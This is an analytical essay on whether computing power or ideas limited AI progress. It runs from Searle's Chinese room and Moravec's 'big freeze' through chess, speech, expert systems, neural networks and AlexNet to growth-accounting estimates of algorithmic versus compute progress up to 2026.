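The philosopher John Searle also denied that computing power was sufficient, but for a different reason. Reviewing *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in 1999, he accepted for the sake of argument all of Kurzweil's claims about the growth of computing power and what computers would be able to do. He objected that none of this bears on consciousness or understanding.

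Searle argued that a computer can process symbols without understanding them. In his example, a man who cannot play chess is locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him signs that, unknown to him, stand for positions on a board, and he uses the book to find which signs to pass back. With a good enough book he wins, and the people outside think he understands chess, but he doesn't. Searle argued that a computer running a chess program doesn't understand chess either, because it is in the same position as the man. He thought neural networks make no difference, because an ordinary symbol-processing machine can carry out any computation that they can. In his view, simulating a brain would not produce consciousness, just as simulating a stomach would not digest a pizza.

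In Searle's Chinese room, a faster computer only lets the man turn the pages of his rulebook more quickly. If Searle is right, no number of operations per second is sufficient for a mind, whether 10^14 or 10^40. He allowed that people might one day build a conscious artificial system, but only if it reproduced what neurons do physically. Critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and symbols understands Chinese, and Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand the language.

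Moravec and Kurzweil's hardware claim is mostly about what machines can do, and Searle had already conceded that point. His objection would apply in full to a robot that could do any job as well as a person. It matters only to someone whose standard for human-level AI includes an inner life. For that person, the dates on which supercomputers passed 10^14 or 2 × 10^16 operations per second don't show whether brain-scale compute was sufficient.

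## Was compute the binding constraint before deep learning?

Nobody had brain-scale compute before 2005, so the fact that it did not later produce human-level AI is little evidence about the decades before. Compute could still have been the binding constraint in those decades, meaning that more of it would have advanced AI more than better ideas, more data or more staff. Moravec's main evidence for this comes from a history of the machines that AI researchers used.

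### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec wrote that from 1960 to 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times as powerful, while the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. He called this "the big freeze". The hundred-thousand-fold increase fits his price trend, in which computing power per dollar doubled every two years until 1980 and every 18 months after that, for a total of about 17 doublings.

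| Period | Typical AI machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| late 1950s | IBM 704 | about that of a 1998 supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
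| 1994 | personal computer or workstation | a few thousand dollars | 30 MIPS |
| 1998 | personal computer or workstation | a few thousand dollars | 500 MIPS |

Moravec attributed the freeze to politics and money. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the American government funded AI in case it suddenly worked. Military support shrank at the end of the Vietnam War, and AI laboratories kept their old machines while the weapons laboratories bought one new supercomputer after another. Around 1990 AI machines could hardly get any cheaper, so the falling price of computing power began to buy more speed instead.

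In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) gave two explanations of where the gains had gone. He wrote that the money available fell as fast as the price of computing, and the caption to his chart on the same page adds that the number of machines grew greatly and that this dilution absorbed the gains. The first explanation implies that the field's total compute stayed flat, while the second implies that it grew enormously and only the computing power available to each program stayed the same.

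A researcher with a Sun-3 in 1985 had one MIPS to himself, whereas in 1975 a whole laboratory shared a PDP-10 that was slightly slower. Moravec mentioned the relief of escaping the delays of time-sharing. So the compute that each person could use probably rose during the freeze, perhaps tenfold or more. As prices fell, ten researchers could have pooled their money for a machine ten times as fast, but they mostly chose the convenience of having their own slower machines.

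After 1990 the power of the computers used for AI doubled every year, and programs soon read printed text, transcribed speech and steered vehicles across the country. Moravec wrote that "seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting". One of his examples comes from reasoning, where researchers had felt the shortage of computing power least. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, and at 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years.

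This is the pattern we would expect if compute was the binding constraint, but it is a single episode, and other things also changed in the 1990s. Large collections of recorded speech and scanned text became available, and statistical methods spread. AI also progressed before 1990, when researchers developed expert systems, statistical speech recognition and backpropagation on machines of about 1 MIPS. Moravec's statement that the field "marked time" for thirty years fits mobile robots much better than AI as a whole. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* reports that his own robot took five hours to travel 30 metres in 1980.

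### Typical machines and the largest ones

Hanson asked in 1998 whether progress followed the typical researcher's computer or the largest one any researcher could use. If it followed the largest, the freeze would have to hold for those machines too. Moravec answered that AI could not afford supercomputers and that the Connection Machine had been little help to him.

Moravec had worked with the larger machines himself, so his fuller account of them is useful. Robotics groups kept trying to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers for vision. Each took about five years to become practical, by which time ordinary computers could do the job for less. Several laboratories received Connection Machines and hardly used them. Chess programmers got time on Control Data and Cray supercomputers only because the makers were testing the machines before shipping them to the weapons laboratories. Moravec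 had also run learning programs on a few dozen networked workstations at once, for weeks over the holidays, but nobody could control a robot that way because other users complained.

Moravec overstated the lack of money when he told Hanson that the few millions spent on AI over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer. ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, spent about $15 million on speech understanding alone between 1971 and 1976, and the first Cray supercomputer cost less than $10 million. By Moravec's own account, AI programs of the early 1960s had run on the supercomputers of the day. Funders could have bought one large machine for AI in the 1970s, though only by giving up most of the staff. Moravec thought another, minor reason they did not was that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that AI did not need such machines.

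The evidence from individual programs mostly supports Moravec's figures for typical machines. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, which discussed a world of toy blocks in English, on a PDP-6 around 1970, and the medical program MYCIN ran on a PDP-10. By the end of the 1980s, the largest machines had become more powerful. Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec worked, had Warp, an array of ten processors that could perform 100 million floating-point operations a second. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau and three colleagues described training neural networks on it at 17 million connections a second. That was far faster than a workstation, and Pomerleau went on to train a network that steered a van. So a few researchers did have much more than 1 MIPS, and they used it in the fields that Moravec expected to benefit.

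Hanson also objected that many researchers had chosen problems limited by knowledge, where faster machines might not have helped. Moravec replied that they were wrong to copy only conscious thought, but he gave no measurements. Answering the question requires comparing fields.

### Hardware and software in chess

Chess escaped the freeze. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored chess programs at one time or another, largely for the publicity. Their ratings rose from about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to more than 2,700 in 1997, which Moravec took as an early view of what the rest of AI would do with similar machines. Ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player who is D points ahead should score this share of the points:

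1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points means 76 per cent and a lead of 400 means 91 per cent.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, fitted the strength of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 against the compute they used. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points, and compute accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in strength. But software improved over the same years, and a fit that includes only compute attributes the gains from both to compute. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 120 points by itself, and that programmers add another 120 in the time compute takes to grow tenfold. The fit will show 240 points per tenfold increase and an almost perfect correlation, even though half the gain came from better software.

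Thompson and colleagues defended the causal reading by pointing to experiments in each field which show that more compute improves results. That settles the direction of the effect but not its size, which can be measured directly for chess. In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his program Belle against each other that differed only in how far ahead they looked. Grace (2013) reports in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that each extra level of search was worth about 200 points for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. An extra level takes about six times the speed, so 200 points per level is about 260 points per tenfold increase in speed, which is close to the fitted figure.

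But matches between versions of one program exaggerate the differences. In later tests, two versions of Stockfish, a leading free chess program, were 631 points apart when they played each other but only 379 apart on a list that compared them with many programs. If Belle's results were exaggerated as much, the true figure would be about 155.

Grace concluded that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades and that hardware could account for roughly half of the gain, though she called the estimates very noisy. David Levy and Monty Newborn had earlier credited hardware with 200 points per level of search between 1978 and 1989. Grace rejected their analysis because it would mean programmers had achieved almost nothing in those eleven years. The program Rybka gained about 200 points between two versions on equivalent hardware.

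The clearest way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to run a new program on an old machine. Michael Hippke simulated this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8 could examine and having it play thousands of games against slower copies of itself and older programs. At 68 MIPS, about the speed of an Intel 486 chip sold in 1994, it played at an Elo rating of 2,850, which was Kasparov's level. Moravec had rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, so Stockfish reached that level with about a forty-thousandth of Deep Blue's compute.

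Hippke revised the date a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using speeds measured by running Stockfish on old processors. He now estimated that Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer in 1997, while the home-computer programs of the time did not reach it until about 2006. His table allows an even earlier date, since Stockfish 8 needed to examine only about 90,000 positions per move, which a 75 MHz Pentium of 1995 could do in 15 seconds. Deep Blue examined about 36 billion in a three-minute move. Either date could be off by several years, because old machines had little memory and the rating lists for people and computers are only loosely connected.

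He also tried the reverse, running an old program on a new machine to see how much hardware alone would have achieved. Rebel, a strong program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, a result too lopsided to measure the gap between them. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* he therefore compared Stockfish's 2013 and 2021 versions. Processors of similar price had become eight times as fast, but the old version needed 32 times the compute to match the new one, so hardware contributed three doublings and software five.

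| Source | Period | Share of the gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | 88 per cent, including any software gains that rose in step |
| Grace | about 1970–2013 | about half, very uncertain |
| Hippke | 2013–2021 | 30 to 50 per cent, in fast games only |

Chess software has continued to improve. *PAWN* (2026) gives the original Stockfish, from 2008, an estimated rating of 2,747 and Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,692. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts a gap of ΔE rating points into a compute factor of e^(ΔE/143). The 945-point gap between the two versions is therefore equivalent to about 740 times as much compute, if both ratings assume similar hardware.

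These comparisons understate how much compute mattered, because programmers used it to find the better software. Paul Christiano pointed out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that large computers had produced some of the knowledge in modern programs, such as endgame tables and learned rules of thumb. Stockfish's developers test their changes by playing huge numbers of games on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, so a programmer in 1994 could hardly have developed Stockfish 8 on a 486, even though it could have run on one.

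### Speech recognition

Unusually, the planners of ARPA's speech project wrote down beforehand how much compute they expected to need. They wanted a system that understood connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and made errors in fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. They allowed it to take a few times as long as the speech itself, running on a 100-MIPS machine, about a hundred times as fast as the laboratories' own computers.

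In 1976 Harpy, a Carnegie Mellon program, met the target with about 5 per cent errors. It used about 30 million instructions for each second of speech, a tenth of the allowance. HWIM, a rival from Bolt Beranek and Newman, used about 500 million and understood fewer than half of its test sentences. Harpy's designers had compiled every sentence its grammar allowed into one large network, and the program followed only the most promising paths through it. At this stage, a better method mattered more than a tenfold difference in compute.

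Harpy still took about half a minute on a 1-MIPS machine to process one second of speech, which was fast enough for research but too slow to sell. The shortage of computing power became more serious when researchers turned to statistical models that learn from recordings. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II, shown in 1992, could understand any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. According to Moravec, it learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers.

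If one training pass through a hundred hours of recordings takes as much computation as Harpy needed to recognise them, a 1-MIPS computer needs about four months and a 100-MIPS computer about 30 hours. Training takes several passes, and researchers have to repeat it whenever they change the model. Storage was another obstacle in the 1970s, since the recordings fill about 11 gigabytes at 16,000 two-byte samples a second.

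IBM's researchers began working on statistical speech recognition in the early 1970s, so the basic idea already existed. Faster machines would probably have advanced the field sooner, but only if somebody had also collected the recordings and other researchers had been willing to give up rules written by linguists. More compute or more data alone would have achieved little.

### Expert systems, the Fifth Generation and Cyc

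Expert systems are the best evidence for Hanson's side. They store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a simple program chains the rules together to reach a conclusion. A PDP-10 was enough to run Stanford's MYCIN, which had about 500 rules for choosing antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists judged 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for members of the Stanford faculty.

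The difficulty was in extending such programs. The computer maker Digital used a program called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. By the late 1980s it had more than 10,000 rules, and Digital's staff had to rewrite many of them each year as the products changed. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the work on such programs at Stanford, called the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A faster computer would have applied the rules more quickly, but interviewing experts and writing down what they knew would have taken just as long. An ordinary laptop can now run a program of XCON's size thousands of times faster, but the program would be just as narrow.

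Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about $400 million, comes closer to a real experiment because it greatly increased speed while running roughly the same kind of program. The government wanted parallel computers that could perform between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, when existing machines managed at most about 100,000. It hoped to use them for translation, conversation and expert advice. The project's institute reported that its largest prototypes reached about 100 million, but the hoped-for applications did not follow.

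Speed rose a thousandfold with hardly any gain in ability, which suggests that something other than speed limited logic programs. But the fastest machines were ready only near the end of the project, so researchers had little time to use them. And if one inference takes 100 instructions, these machines ran at about 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, so he could say that the project never came near the required level. The result therefore counts against the view that compute was the main limit on logic programming in the 1980s, but has no bearing on what brain-scale machines would do.

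Automated reasoning also shows direct signs that methods were the limit. Grace collected solving times for a standard problem in the field, which is to find out whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a long logical formula satisfies it. One such formula took about 1,800 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Faster computers could explain about a fourfold speedup, and nearly all of the remaining factor of 4,000 came from programs that learned from dead ends in their search. A computer a hundred times slower than the one used in 1996 would have needed only 11 seconds, if the problem had fitted in its memory. But João Marques-Silva, who reported the times, chose his examples to illustrate fast progress, and in competitions on fixed hardware between 2007 and 2011, programs of this kind became only about 5 to 15 per cent faster a year.

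Cyc took the reliance on knowledge furthest. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began writing down common sense by hand, for example that people who die stay dead. In 1986 he thought about 250,000 rules would be needed. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million statements, roughly a hundred times as many, but still lacked the general understanding he had hoped would let it learn the rest by reading. Computers became hundreds of thousands of times more powerful in those decades, so compute cannot have been the main limit on writing the statements.

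Moravec thought that machines would have to learn most of their knowledge, and that researchers wrote rules by hand partly because their computers were too weak for learning. Language models have since learned from text much of the knowledge Lenat wanted, using a vast amount of compute. Cyc and the expert systems show that more compute would have done little for their own methods, but enough of it might still have advanced AI by letting researchers choose other methods. In 1984, though, a learning program would also have lacked text to learn from, because so little writing was available in electronic form.

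### Neural networks from 1986 to 2006

Researchers who did want machines to learn had backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three authors of the paper that popularised it, later explained why it disappointed them. By the 1990s most people in machine learning had given up on the method, according to Hinton (2015), in *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*. It did not seem to make good use of many layers, except in a few special designs, and it worked badly in networks that feed their output back into themselves. Hinton wrote that "we all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed", and he gave four real reasons:

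- The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
- The computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers set the network's starting weights badly.
- They used the wrong non-linearity, the function that turns a unit's total input into its output.

The usual non-linearity was an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than a quarter. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope at every layer, so after ten layers the signal may have shrunk by a factor of a million, and the early layers hardly learn. Badly chosen starting weights also shrink or inflate the signal. The replacement, max(0, x), has a slope of 1 for every positive input.

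The last two reasons on Hinton's list concern ideas that need no extra computing power. The new function takes less computation than the old one, and Kunihiko Fukushima had used it in a model of vision in 1969. Anyone could have tried both improvements on a workstation in 1986. Karpathy's modernised version of the 1989 digit reader, which cut errors by 60 per cent without a larger network, gives a rough idea of how much such missing ideas could help at that scale. But these ideas help most in deep networks, which hardly anyone had the data or machines to train, so little drew attention to them.

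A millionfold shortage is 20 doublings. At one doubling every 12 to 18 months, it would have lasted from 1986 until some time between 2006 and 2016, which fits the history well. Computers improved a great deal between 1990 and 2006, yet most researchers still avoided neural networks. This could mean that computers were still too slow for neural networks to work well, or that a lack of data and ideas was holding them back. Both explanations are consistent with Hinton's list.

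Hinton's own diagnosis also changed. In *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* (2006), he wrote that earlier learning algorithms had "serious computational weaknesses", and proposed training a network one layer at a time on unlabelled data before using backpropagation. In the abstract of an undated talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he blamed the shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of adjusting the weights well, and did not mention slow computers. By 2015 he thought the layer-by-layer stage was unnecessary for getting the weights right and mainly helped when labelled examples were scarce.

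Even that substitute needed hardware. Yann LeCun told *Communications of the ACM* that it depended on powerful computers and large amounts of data, which researchers had only recently obtained. The datasets also took separate work. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts how Fei-Fei Li built an image collection that most of her colleagues considered absurdly large. Faster processors, including the graphics chips that came into use at about the same time, would not have produced that collection.

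Hinton's list weakens the part of Hanson's argument that relied on researchers' views of what was limiting them, since a whole field was wrong about that for twenty years. But hindsight is biased too, because by 2015 large networks were succeeding on fast machines, which made slow machines an easy explanation for earlier failures. Nobody has estimated how far a team in 1990 could have got with the best methods of 2015 and all the labelled images it could collect.

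### The verdict by field

| Field and period | What would have helped most | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early reasoning and translation programs, 1956 to about 1966 | Better methods and knowledge of language | Moderate: these projects had some of the largest computers of the day |
| Vision and mobile robots, 1970 to 1990 | Compute | High for the pace of experiments, low for how far the methods of the time would have gone |
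| Chess, 1956 to 1997 | Compute, with software close behind | High that compute helped, moderate that it helped most |
| Speech recognition, 1971 to 1976 | Better search methods | Moderate |
| Speech recognition, 1976 to the early 1990s | Compute and recorded speech together | Moderate |
| Expert systems, logic programming and Cyc, 1970 to 2008 | Knowledge, or a way to learn it | High for those methods, low for whether more compute would have led people to better ones |
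| Neural networks, 1986 to 2006 | Compute and labelled data together | Moderate |

Moravec's case is strongest in his own field, robot vision, and weakest in fields where researchers wrote down knowledge by hand. For AI as a whole, the answer depends on how much weight each field gets and whether more compute would have led researchers to change fields. Researchers who wrote rules in 1980 might have trained networks instead if they had had a thousand times the compute, and comparisons within a single field can't measure that effect.

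The shortage of compute also had different causes at different times. Around 1960, AI laboratories already had some of the fastest computers in the world, so no funder could have given them much more. In the 1970s and 1980s, machines a hundred times as fast as theirs were on sale, but no one with enough money was willing to buy them for the laboratories, and the lack of compute held back vision research.

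## Was compute the binding constraint from 2009 to 2026?

From about 2007, vision researchers could buy their own fast machines for a few hundred dollars, because video-game players had already paid for their development. A graphics processor, or GPU, works out the colours of many pixels by doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers in parallel. Training a neural network is mostly the same kind of arithmetic.

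The years that followed were close to a natural experiment. Chip makers had designed graphics cards for games, so compute for neural networks became much cheaper for reasons unrelated to neural-network research. If compute had been the binding constraint, old methods should have begun to work once researchers ran them on the new hardware.

### Old methods on graphics cards

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng used graphics cards for the layer-by-layer training that Hinton had proposed three years earlier. Training had been so slow that researchers kept to small models or few examples. On a graphics card, a network with 100 million connections took about a day to train instead of several weeks. Raina and colleagues reported a speedup of up to 70 times over a dual-core processor in one version of the abstract and 55 times in another.

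In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested whether faster training would make an old method work well. They used ordinary backpropagation to train a plain network, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, to read handwritten digits. A GTX 280 graphics card made the training about 40 times faster. Other groups had given up on such networks and moved to more complicated methods, the best of which made 39 or 40 mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

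| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Mistakes in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 23 | 49 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 44 | 46 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 67 | 41 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 115 | 35 |
| 9 | 8.9 | 108 | 44 |

Training the best network would have taken more than six months on the group's ordinary processor, and over ten years on one from the 1990s, which was at least 20 times slower. Its gain over earlier methods is small, given that chance alone can move a count of 35 mistakes by about six. It is fair to conclude that an old method with enough compute equalled the best new ones.

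The method was old but carefully chosen. Hinton blamed the earlier failure of backpropagation partly on badly set starting weights and the wrong non-linearity. Cireşan's group used a stretched S-shaped curve that LeCun and his colleagues had used in 1998. Its slope at the centre is 1.14, compared with 0.25 for the logistic function. With the group's starting weights, a layer of 1,000 neurons passes on a small signal at almost unchanged strength. So the remedies known in 1998 were good enough to train nine layers, but researchers had lacked the time to find that out.

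Compute also made up for some of the missing data. Before each pass through the 60,000 training images, the program bent, rotated and stretched each one, so the network rarely trained on the same picture twice. Other researchers had published the technique in 2003. It works for digits because a slightly bent 3 is still a 3, but distorting photographs of spaniels can't produce photographs of terriers.

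Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". A year later, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), the group combined the outputs of several networks and beat every published result. They used graphics cards that they rated more than 50 times as fast as standard processors.

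Such ratios depend on how well the program for the slower machine is written. In 2010, engineers at Intel, which sells ordinary processors, tuned the programs for both machines and reported that a GTX 280 was on average only 2.5 times as fast as an Intel processor across 14 kinds of calculation. The true gain for neural networks probably lay between the two figures. That was still a large gain from a graphics card that cost a few hundred dollars, and it required no new idea about learning.

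### AlexNet and its ablations

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto produced the result that persuaded the rest of the field. Their network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million weights and learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million labelled examples in Fei-Fei Li's ImageNet collection. In that year's ImageNet competition, the correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3 per cent of the images, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards that cost about $500 each. If each card was as fast as 50 ordinary processors, one processor would have needed about a year and a half.

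Krizhevsky and his colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and keep the rest. They measured most of these by the share of images the network got wrong on its first guess. By this measure, the full network's error rate on the 2010 competition images was 37.5 per cent, compared with 45.7 per cent for the best earlier method.

| What they removed | Extra errors (percentage points) |
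|---|---|
| Any one of the middle layers | about 2 |
| The second card, with half as many feature detectors in each layer | 1.7 |
| A step that balances the activity of neighbouring detectors | 1.4 |
| Random changes to the colours of training images | more than 1 |
| Overlap between the patches that the network summarises | 0.4 |

No single change accounts for more than a quarter of the eight-point lead. Two other methods contributed more than these figures show. A smaller test network reached a given level of error six times as fast with the non-linearity max(0, x) as with the S-shaped curve, so an idea from 1969 had the same effect there as a sixfold increase in compute. Dropout prevented the network from memorising its examples but doubled the training time.

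Nobody ran the two most relevant ablations, which were training the same network without graphics cards and training it on the cards without ImageNet. A network with sixty million weights would have memorised a small collection of photographs, and training it on 1.2 million photographs with one processor and no graphics cards would have taken longer than most researchers would wait. ImageNet first appeared in 2009, just as the cards came into use, so data and compute increased together. The photograph results support Hinton's view that both compute and labelled data were scarce. The digit results are cleaner evidence for compute, because the digit collection had existed since the 1990s.

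### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that the kind of hardware mattered as well as the amount. She says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than competing ideas.

Her main example is the long neglect of neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and layered image networks by the 1980s, but the usual processors ran instructions in sequence and fetched data through a single channel to memory, so they spent most of their time waiting for data when multiplying large tables of numbers. The special machines of the period, such as the Connection Machine and those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, suited programs that manipulate logical statements. So did Lisp and Prolog, the languages AI students had to learn, which were awkward for writing neural networks.

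Two projects show how much the choice of hardware could matter. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on ten million images from the internet, using 1,000 ordinary machines with 16,000 processor cores in total for three days (*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, 2012). A year later, Adam Coates and his colleagues did the same task with a few machines full of graphics cards (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*). Hooker puts the hardware at two processor cores and four graphics cards.

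But the first project also shows that ordinary processors could train deep networks if someone paid for enough of them. Hooker's statement that this "simply wasn't possible" is fair for a university in 1995 but too strong for a company like Google in 2012. The lottery is best understood as a difference in price, since the same money buys far more useful compute for some ideas than for others.

The price of general-purpose computing fell fairly smoothly through these years, but the price of the arithmetic that neural networks need dropped suddenly when programmers learned to use graphics cards that were already in the shops. This is a problem for anyone who forecasts AI from a single curve of computing prices. Kurzweil had allowed for something similar in his price curve, but Moravec's measure, MIPS, could not represent it.

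Hooker expected the hardware lottery to become harsher. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and a design pays off only if its use lasts more than about three years. Chip makers therefore design for methods that customers already use. Her example of a method that loses out is the capsule network, a 2017 design for image recognition that runs tolerably on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that AI laboratories use.

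*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it one token at a time. That example now looks weaker, because Inception Labs released a text-diffusion model in February 2025 that produced over 1,000 tokens a second on ordinary NVIDIA H100 chips. Hooker conceded that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Her account explains the delay of neural networks well, but nobody can count the good ideas that still lack suitable hardware.

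### Splitting progress into compute and algorithms

After 2012 both the compute and the methods changed every year, so no single comparison can separate them. Researchers borrowed a technique from economics called growth accounting. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow measured how much of America's growth came from more machines and more hours of work, and credited the remainder to better technology. For AI the equation is

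effective compute = A × T

where T is the compute used in training and A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute that a fixed level of performance requires. If T grows fourfold in a year and A threefold, a new system performs as one trained with twelve times the compute and last year's methods would have done. Researchers can estimate T from what developers publish. They usually infer A as whatever improvement T leaves unexplained.

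Grace had found that algorithms in several older fields of computing improved between half as fast and as fast as hardware. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI cited her work in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) and measured algorithmic progress in image recognition. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved every eight months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

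Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the method from predicting text to solving problems. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark exactly as difficult as the model is capable. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. They then fitted

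capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

in which b measures the quality of the methods. To find k they used Meta's Llama models. Each generation contains several sizes built with one recipe, so the differences within a generation come from compute. The average k was 0.168.

With that value, frontier models gained 0.297 units a year that compute cannot explain. The remaining 0.253 units must come from compute, which gives

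e^(0.253 / 0.168) ≈ 4.5

so training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's separate count of training runs gives four- to fivefold, which is a useful check on the calculation. The gain from methods is equivalent to

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

or a sixfold fall in the compute needed each year. By this split, algorithms provided 54 per cent of the progress and compute 46 per cent.

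The split depends heavily on k. Algorithms account for 47 per cent of the progress with the k of 0.20 estimated from Llama 2, and 73 per cent with the 0.12 estimated from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues distrusted the lower value of k but found no reason to drop it. They put the range for algorithmic progress at 1- to 50-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
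|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues | benchmarks, most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | benchmarks, models with the most efficient methods | 9-fold (3 to 40) |

Even an exact split would not show which input was the binding constraint, because growth accounting leaves out the costs of the inputs. A share of 46 per cent reflects how much compute people added and does not measure how much they would have gained from adding more.

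The yearly gain of the best models on this scale rose from 0.35 units to 0.69 around April 2024, a change that compute is unlikely to explain. If compute contributed 0.25 units a year throughout, the contribution of methods rose from 0.10 to 0.44. Reasoning models arrived in the same year, so part of the apparent gain from methods came from compute spent on answering, which T leaves out. The result is also tentative, because the same test falsely detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated cases that had none.

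### Why the split may mislead

The remainder credited to algorithms includes everything that nobody measured, such as better training text and any error in the compute estimate. Another problem is that the equation assumes an improvement multiplies effective compute by the same amount at every scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by estimating how much individual improvements contributed to algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for the period implies a 22,000-fold gain. They removed later improvements, such as better optimisers and ways of marking word order, from small transformers and found that most were worth less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer itself, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their separate effects would have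 given 21.7. Adding published estimates for changes they did not test, such as better training text, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they changed the scale. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its lead widens. By extending the fitted lines, they estimated a 77-fold lead at 2017 compute levels and a 352-fold lead at 2023 levels.

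Switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text to Hoffmann's gave another 3.7-fold gain at the largest compute budgets and almost none at small ones. Including a factor of 2.6 for improvements that work equally well at any scale, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. The two changes whose gains depend on compute account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

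The figures for 2023 are extrapolations across several factors of ten, from models with at most 29 million parameters. Nobody has spent years tuning LSTMs for large budgets, as many have for transformers, so the true gap could be smaller. The pattern is more reliable than the numbers. Gundlach's group estimated that better algorithms had brought only about a 20-fold gain over the whole period at a budget of 10^16 operations, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

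If they are right, much of what growth accounting credits to algorithms was progress that people could use only because compute had grown. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme formula for this:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose algorithms (A) and compute (T) are both 100, so capability is 10,000. Raising A alone to 1,000 leaves capability unchanged. Raising T alone to 1,000 gives 100,000, and raising both gives 1,000,000. Growth accounting would divide this hundredfold gain equally between compute and algorithms, although better algorithms without more compute would not have raised capability.

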